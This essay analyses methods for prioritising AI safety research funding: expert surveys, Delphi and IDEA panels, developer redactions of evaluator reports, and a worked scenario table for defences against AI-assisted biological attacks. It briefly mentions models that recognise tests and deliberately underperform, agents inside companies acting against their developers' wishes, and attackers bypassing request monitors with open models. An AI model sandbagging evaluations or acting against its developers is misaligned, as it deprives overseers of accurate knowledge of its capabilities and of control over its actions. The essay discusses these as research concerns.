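Researchers with no ties to industry still have a stake if a high score could bring money to their own subject. Of the 53 respondents to the AI survey, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong sign of opportunities for funders. One would also expect this result from people rating work they had chosen to do, and someone who rates ten areas needs to score only one of them that highly to count among the 52. The responses were anonymous, so the team could not check whether people favoured their own research. They argue that asking everyone to rate familiar areas makes the bias more uniform. A uniform bias would leave the ranking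 unchanged, but the bias will vary if some areas are rated only by people who work on them and others are also rated by outsiders.

Specialists do not always favour their own subject. In the medical grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, the evaluators closest to a proposal's topic gave it lower scores, perhaps because they could see more of its faults. But those evaluators were judging other people's proposals, and an AI researcher who rates a whole area may be affecting their own chances of a grant.

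In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, especially about their own subject. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, 34 specialists, who gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts to prevent one, about the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. They may know something that other experts don't, or they may have chosen the subject because it alarmed them. When the whole panel picked its greatest concerns from all 24 risks, three of the five most popular choices were also in the top five for severity. This indirect evidence suggests that specialists' worries about their own subjects didn't produce a completely different list, although the two questions differed and many of the same people answered both.

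### Evidence that developers control

Even an expert with no stake in the result may have to rely on evidence that developers choose to release. The terms of access can vary, as Anthropic's dealings with METR in the autumn of 2026 show. METR published three pieces of work on the company's models. METR (2026) summarises its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's account of misalignment risks. The third is the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

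| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment review (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
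| Research acceleration (November) | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Over these months, METR gained access to more evidence and firmer rights to publish its conclusions. But in November, when METR had seen the most evidence, readers saw the least of the key evidence. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

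The public and private versions of one of Anthropic's reports show how this could affect a ranking. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone rating research on automated AI development from the public report alone would have had less reason to consider it urgent.

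Developers don't always withhold so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. They may have withheld less because an account of how a company's agents misbehave is less useful to a rival than details of how the company speeds up its research.

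Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving selected outsiders access instead of publishing everything, because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, replying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. Cotra's argument also applies to priority setting, because even if the six evaluators share their conclusions,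 other researchers cannot look for mistakes in evidence they have not seen.

Secrecy is a particular problem for a Delphi study, which depends on experts explaining their answers to one another. An evaluator who has seen confidential data can give a high rating but not the reason for it, so the other experts cannot tell whether it reflects knowledge or prejudice. In a CHNRI exercise, the evaluator can score without giving reasons, and so without breaching confidentiality, but that score is only one among many. Organisers could improve both methods by giving every scorer the conclusions that evaluators are free to publish and a list of what they are based on.

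Developers' control of models also affects what research outsiders can do. One respondent to the AI survey suggested that support for forecasting research should help independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models. Without that access, $10 million might achieve much less at a university than at a developer. Two people could therefore give the same project different tractability ratings because one imagined it at a university and the other at a developer.

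### What medicine does about industry ties

Defenders of the methods can point out that health researchers set priorities despite similar problems. Drug companies pay for many clinical trials and employ many of the people who understand a new drug best. Some rare diseases have only a few dozen specialists in the world, most of whom know each other.

But medicine has rules for handling these ties, and AI safety mostly lacks such rules. American drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database, so the organisers of an exercise can check what a scorer has received. A company that wants to sell a new drug must also give regulators its trial data, even if a leak could help its rivals. Anthropic's evaluators work under agreements with the company. Medicine shows that experts with industry ties can still be useful, provided others can see the ties and someone independent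 can see the data.

The James Lind Alliance avoids the problem by excluding companies. Doing the same in AI safety would make the process look fairer, but forecasts would probably be worse, because developers' staff know about unpublished failed experiments and how often safeguards work or fail. Organisers could instead let company staff propose ideas and comment on the facts, then publish the ranking both with and without their scores. The dispute about bias hardly matters if the two versions agree, and if they don't, funders can see which areas are affected.

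Organisers can also bring in more outsiders, such as epidemiologists for biological risks, bank investigators for fraud and engineers from other dangerous industries. They will know less about AI, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of AI researchers. Suppose 53 AI specialists have errors with a correlation of 0.2, so that they count as 4.6 independent raters. Adding 53 more such specialists would raise that only to 4.8. Adding five equally accurate outsiders with independent errors instead would raise it to 9.6, if the organisers gave each group's average score equal weight. If the outsiders' errors had twice the variance, the figure would be about 6.5. Counting all 58 people equally would lose most of the benefit, because the five outsiders would have less than a tenth of the total weight.

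Finding outsiders is easier than getting them to respond. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across subjects, but hardly anyone rated fairness or privacy. They suggest paying respondents in future. Paying 500 people $200 each would cost $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to imagine spending on a single research area.

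## Which parts of the methods survive

Paying respondents would give organisers more ratings, but organisers would still have to decide how to use them. Organisers can keep, change or drop each part of a priority-setting exercise separately. Each part depends on different conditions, so the five differences between AI safety and the older fields damage some parts much more than others.

| Part | What it needs | Its use in AI safety |
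|---|---|---|
| Stated context | A clear description of the situation scorers should imagine | Survives, with a date and a scenario added |
| Open call for ideas | People who know of promising research | Survives |
| Separate criteria | Questions that scorers understand in the same way | Needs rewording and a criterion for adoption |
| Independent scoring with "don't know" | Scorers who know the subject and make different mistakes | Survives as a record of opinion, unproven as a forecast |
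| Shared reasons and revision | Reasons that experts are free to disclose | Survives, except where the evidence is secret |
| Measures of agreement | Enough people rating the same items | Survives if the list is short |
| People from outside the field | Questions that outsiders can answer | Needs a different task |
| Single final ranking | All of the above, plus a shared unit of harm and stable facts | Fails across threats, usable within one |

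A single ranking of the whole field fails because it requires so many conditions to hold at once. Even in health, the exact order is uncertain. In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, the top idea scored 86.0, but its 95% confidence interval (80.5 to 90.0) overlapped with that of the seventh idea (75.0 to 85.6).

### Parts that need little change

Organisers can state the context of a priority-setting exercise even when the field has no shared unit of harm or paradigm, and doing so matters more in an unsettled field. If they don't say which AI models they have in mind, one scorer may imagine today's models and another those of 2028.

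An open call for ideas also works despite all five differences, because people can propose good research without agreeing on how to rank it. Song and colleagues e-mailed nearly 1,000 members and affiliates of a global health society and ended up with 163 distinct ideas. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their own list, so the ideas that respondents added came too late to be scored. Organisers could keep a call open between exercises and add new problems as they appear.

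Separate criteria need more work. Organisers have to base answerability questions on a stated result, and they should restore the question of whether anyone would use the solution. But separate scores are useful even when nobody knows how to combine them.

Scorers also need a way to say they don't know, and many will use it. In the test on celebrities' ages, Rudan and colleagues report that typically 44 of the 122 students chose "not sure" and seven left the answer blank. When organisers ask for quantities rather than yes-or-no answers, they should also report the median. Students' guesses of the distance to Sirius had a median of 6,900 light years but a mean of 5.8 billion, because a few guesses were wildly high.

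Measures of agreement cost almost nothing, since organisers can calculate them from scores they already have. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of scorers who answer yes, undecided and no, the measure that Song and colleagues used is:

agreement = *p*₁^*p*₁ × *p*₂^*p*₂ × *p*₃^*p*₃

An empty category counts as 1. Agreement is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 1/3 when the answers are evenly split across the three categories. The measure therefore distinguishes panels with the same average but different opinions. But it ignores how far apart the answers are, so a panel split equally between yes and no gets 0.5, the same as one split equally between yes and undecided. Organisers should therefore publish the counts as well.

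### What discussion adds

Conservation researchers have tested the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which participants score independently but share their reasons. Participants first study a question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The organiser shows them the group's anonymous answers, and they discuss the evidence and what the question means. They then make a second private estimate, which doesn't have to match anyone else's, and the organiser averages the results.

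*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the protocol on 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as coral bleaching and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. The process took five weeks by e-mail, with one conference call. Monitoring agencies later supplied the true values for 13 of the questions.

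Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. One participant lowered an estimate of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements mostly to clarifying ambiguous wording, which remained in two of the questions even after the agencies had reviewed them. This result is encouraging for AI safety, where specialists often interpret the same question differently.

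After the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges, which were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, did so 77% of the time, up from 69%. But it is uncertain how much discussion helped, because people may improve simply by looking at a question twice, and the experiment had no control group that revised its answers without discussion.

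Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 combined, which suggests that a small panel could estimate something like a monitor's success rate, provided its members know the subject and do not all make the same mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that CHNRI needs about 50 scorers, because that finding was about the stability of a long list of yes-or-no scores, not the accuracy of numerical estimates.

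Organisers have also used the protocol for questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants privately scored emerging issues, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers avoided seeking consensus to keep peer pressure from distorting the scores. AI safety organisers could copy this procedure wherever experts are free to give their reasons.

### Whether the most respected experts are the most accurate

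A funder with little time might skip the panel and ask the most respected person in the field. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this approach with 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related subjects at six workshops. The experts rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do, then answered five to ten factual questions in their field.

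Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.85, even though some workshops were made up mostly of strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the workshops, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant.

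Respected experts may still have a small advantage. The six correlations between status and accuracy average about 0.2, but workshops of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect an advantage of that size reliably. After discussion, the group's average answer was still about as accurate as the most respected person's answer, or better. Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops.

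Other studies also found that credentials predict little about accuracy. Hemming and colleagues found no useful link between accuracy and either years of experience or people's ratings of their own knowledge. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports no detectable link between education, publications or experience and the ability to predict whether a finding would hold up when others repeated the study. Skill with numbers and statistics predicted this ability better. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own specialism, giving at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts, compared with 51% for other studies. They were no more accurate about studies in their specialism, and perhaps slightly less.

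The AI survey's organisers chose people mainly for their publications and let them rate the subjects they knew best. Scorers do need some knowledge, as the students' answers about astronomy show. But among people who know enough to understand the question, these findings give organisers little reason to favour the famous ones, so the pool of useful scorers may be larger than the list of leading authors. Organisers would probably learn more about forecasting ability from a short test of numerical reasoning than from a publication list.

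### From checkable facts to the value of research

All these experiments measured accuracy on questions whose answers somebody could later check. Starfish counts also follow from past counts and known biology, while the value of a research project depends on what researchers discover, who uses the findings and what would have happened without the project. Someone who is good at estimating starfish numbers may be no better than anyone else at judging a research proposal.

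Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, came closer to testing judgements about research. For each of 45 pairs of competing ideas from papers on language models, they asked a panel of five researchers, most of whom had published on the topic, which idea had performed better on a set of standard tests. The majority was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

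Each researcher agreed with the panel's majority about 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared professional judgement. If five people toss coins, each will match the majority 69% of the time on average, because their own toss counts towards it. With only 45 pairs, the panels' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be difficult, so experts might do better when they compare broad research areas that differ more.

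The outcomes were partly predictable, however. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 past comparisons was right about 64% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach with 11,488 pairs. Organisers could add such a model to a panel when they want to know which of two monitors will catch more deception on a given test. They couldn't train one to predict which research prevents the most harm, because nobody has thousands of examples with known answers.

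Independent scores and discussion remain useful for recording opinions and estimating facts. The reef experiment is not evidence that an AI safety panel can pick the most valuable research.

### What the public can decide

CHNRI's developers wanted patients and the public to weight the criteria, but most organisers skipped this step. Those who included it found that it hardly changed the results. In a South African exercise on child health, 30 people weighted equity 30% above an equal share and answerability 19% below it. Yoshida and colleagues report that the same 20 ideas stayed at the top.

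Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2019), in *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, surveyed a much larger group of 1,051 people in 73 countries, most without a background in health. They paid each person $1.75 to rate the importance of 15 criteria from 0 to 5. Ratings differed by region for 13 of the criteria, and between people with and without a health background for 11. For example, respect for local beliefs averaged 3.62 among people with a health background and 2.94 among the rest.

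Wazny and colleagues turn a thousand people's ratings into weights by dividing each criterion's average by the sum of the averages. The five standard criteria averaged between 4.32 and 4.42, so each gets between 19.8% and 20.2% of the total weight. These weights would barely change the score of the invented idea in the example used to explain CHNRI, from 62 under equal weights to 61.9.

The question format explains much of this. Most people will say that fairness and reducing disease are both very important if they don't have to choose between them. When an earlier group had to rank the same five criteria, disease burden got a weight of 1.75 and the others between 0.86 and 0.96. Organisers who want to learn what people value should make them choose, for instance by asking them to divide $100 among the criteria.

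In AI safety, the public could have far more influence by comparing harms than by weighting criteria, because the two main surveys imply exchange rates between deaths and money that differ a thousandfold. Organisers could ask people whether they would rather prevent 100 deaths or $1 billion in fraud losses, then vary the sum until the answer changes.

People outside the field can sometimes contribute experience as well as values. In Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, 40 to 70 participants per country, including people living with HIV and frontline health workers, proposed and scored research ideas for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their children. Yoshida and colleagues thought this made the ideas highly relevant to each country, but did not compare them with a list made only by experts. The closest equivalents in AI safety would be fraud victims and bank staff, who know how scams work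 in practice. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the public can contribute only its values when setting research priorities for that threat.

### One exercise, redesigned

Suppose a foundation wants to fund research against biological attacks that use AI. Because the exercise covers one threat, scorers can count everything in attacks stopped. The organisers issue an open call, and after merging the proposals they have four ideas:

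- Request monitor: software that spots requests for weapons help and blocks them.
- Data filtering: removing hazardous material from a model's training data.
- Capability tests: finding out whether a model can help build a weapon, so that its developer can hold it back.
- Tamper-resistant safeguards: protections that still work after someone modifies an open-weight model.

The value of each idea depends on how AI develops, so the organisers write three scenarios. In "closed lead", only closed models can give an attacker serious help. In "open access", anyone can download a model that gives the same help. In "hidden ability", closed models still lead, but they recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them.

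Saeri and colleagues set a precedent by collecting ratings of each risk under two scenarios.

For each idea, scorers estimate the chance that the research meets a stated standard within two years, the chance that developers adopt the result, and the share of attempted attacks it would then stop. For the request monitor under closed lead, suppose the estimates are 80%, 75% and 50%. The expected share of attacks stopped is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30 in 100. Under open access, attackers can avoid the monitor by running a model themselves, so it would stop only 5% of attacks if adopted. The expected share falls to 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 in 100.

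The organisers calculate this product for every scorer, take the median, share the scorers' reasons and let everyone revise their scores. The table shows invented results, measured in attacks stopped per 100 attempts.

| Research idea | Closed lead | Open access | Hidden ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request monitor | 30 | 3 | 27 | 20 |
| Data filtering | 18 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards | 4 | 21 | 8 | 11 |
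| Capability tests | 12 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

A single ranking based on the averages would put the request monitor first and data filtering second. It would not show that the monitor comes last under open access while data filtering comes second in every scenario, or how far each option could fall short of the best choice. If open access came about, a funder who chose the monitor would stop 18 fewer attacks per 100 than with the best choice. For data filtering, the largest such shortfall is 12, under closed lead.

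The average also assumes that the three scenarios are equally likely. Let *q* be the chance of open access, and suppose the other two scenarios share the remaining probability equally. The monitor is then expected to stop 28.5 − 25.5*q* attacks per 100, data filtering 18 − 3*q*, and tamper-resistant safeguards 6 + 15*q*. The monitor is the best choice if *q* is below about 47%, data filtering if *q* is between 47% and 67%, and the safeguards if *q* is above 67%. Two people who disagree about what to fund can use these thresholds to check whether they disagree because they have different views on how likely open access is.

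That question may also deserve some of the money. If the funder could learn in advance which scenario would happen, the best choices would stop 30, 21 and 27 attacks in the three scenarios, or 26 on average. This is 6 more than the monitor's 20, and nearly as many as the capability tests would stop. Health economists call this calculation value of information analysis, and *Ethics and health research priority setting* mentions it as one of the alternatives to scoring. A real forecast would be worth less than the perfect one assumed here.

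The results change again if the funder can afford two projects. Suppose each project stops different attacks, so the funder can add the numbers. The monitor and data filtering have the highest average, at 37, but stop only 18 attacks under open access. The monitor and the tamper-resistant safeguards average 31 and always stop at least 24. That is the highest minimum of any pair, even though data filtering has the highest minimum of any single project.

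These results depend on estimates that scorers may be poor at making. If the monitor would stop only half as many attacks as they think, data filtering is better in every scenario. The organisers should therefore publish the range of answers in each cell and recalculate the results with the more pessimistic ones. The exercise is still manageable. A scorer makes seven judgements per idea: one for the chance that the research succeeds, and one each for adoption and effect in every scenario. A list of 20 ideas would need 140 judgements, far fewer than the 1,025 in the newborn-health exercise.

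The redesign doesn't compare biological attacks with fraud or loss of control, so the foundation would have to divide its budget between threats in a separate step, using the public's comparison of harms and a range of probabilities. The redesign also leaves out research whose result nobody can specify in advance, such as finding better concepts for goal-directed systems. Such work needs its own budget and reviewers who can explain why they find an approach promising.

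### Unranked lists, funders' judgement and a spread

Some conservationists would skip all of this arithmetic and publish an unranked list, and they have a good case. Organisers don't have to decide how much one harm counts against another, and funders can't be misled by a half-point gap between scores. A list can also draw attention to neglected questions, which may be the most useful thing a priority-setting exercise does for a young field. But it gives funders less information than the experts could have provided. The table of scenarios is a compromise, since organisers can publish it with the ideas in alphabetical order and no averages.

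Others would rely on well-informed funders. A good grant-maker knows things that CHNRI scorers don't, such as who would do the work and whether their last project failed. Grant-makers can also act within days and change their minds when a new AI model appears. The funders at the Geneva meeting on child health departed from the researchers' ranking, and some may have had good reasons.

The evidence on expert status is a reason not to rely on one person, however respected, at least for questions of fact. A funder can get much of the benefit of a panel by privately asking eight or ten people for estimates and reasons before deciding. Fairness is harder to achieve this way, because applicants can't see the criteria or challenge a mistake. When a few foundations provide much of a field's money, a subject that one grant-maker overlooks can go without support. Funders could reduce both problems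 by writing down their choices before they see a panel's scores, and publishing their reasons when they depart from those scores.

The remaining alternative is to fund a range of approaches without scoring them. If experts can't tell which ideas will succeed, elaborate scoring wastes money, and backing many approaches protects a funder from choosing only failures. Rudan includes this choice in CHNRI's stated context, so funding a range of approaches is compatible with the method.

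However, dividing money equally among many areas soon leaves too little for each. If Open Philanthropy had divided its $40 million equally among the 105 areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, each would have received about $380,000, less than 4% of the $10 million that respondents imagined, so somebody has to shorten the list. Funding several approaches also doesn't guarantee protection, because five kinds of request monitor would all fail under open access. To choose projects that fail in different circumstances, a funder needs at least a rough version of the scenario table.

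A funder could use scores to remove clearly weak proposals, judgement to choose most of the projects, and a lottery among the rest to allocate perhaps a tenth of the budget. The lottery would support some ideas that both the panel and the funder had underrated, and it would provide the missing test of whether experts can pick good research.
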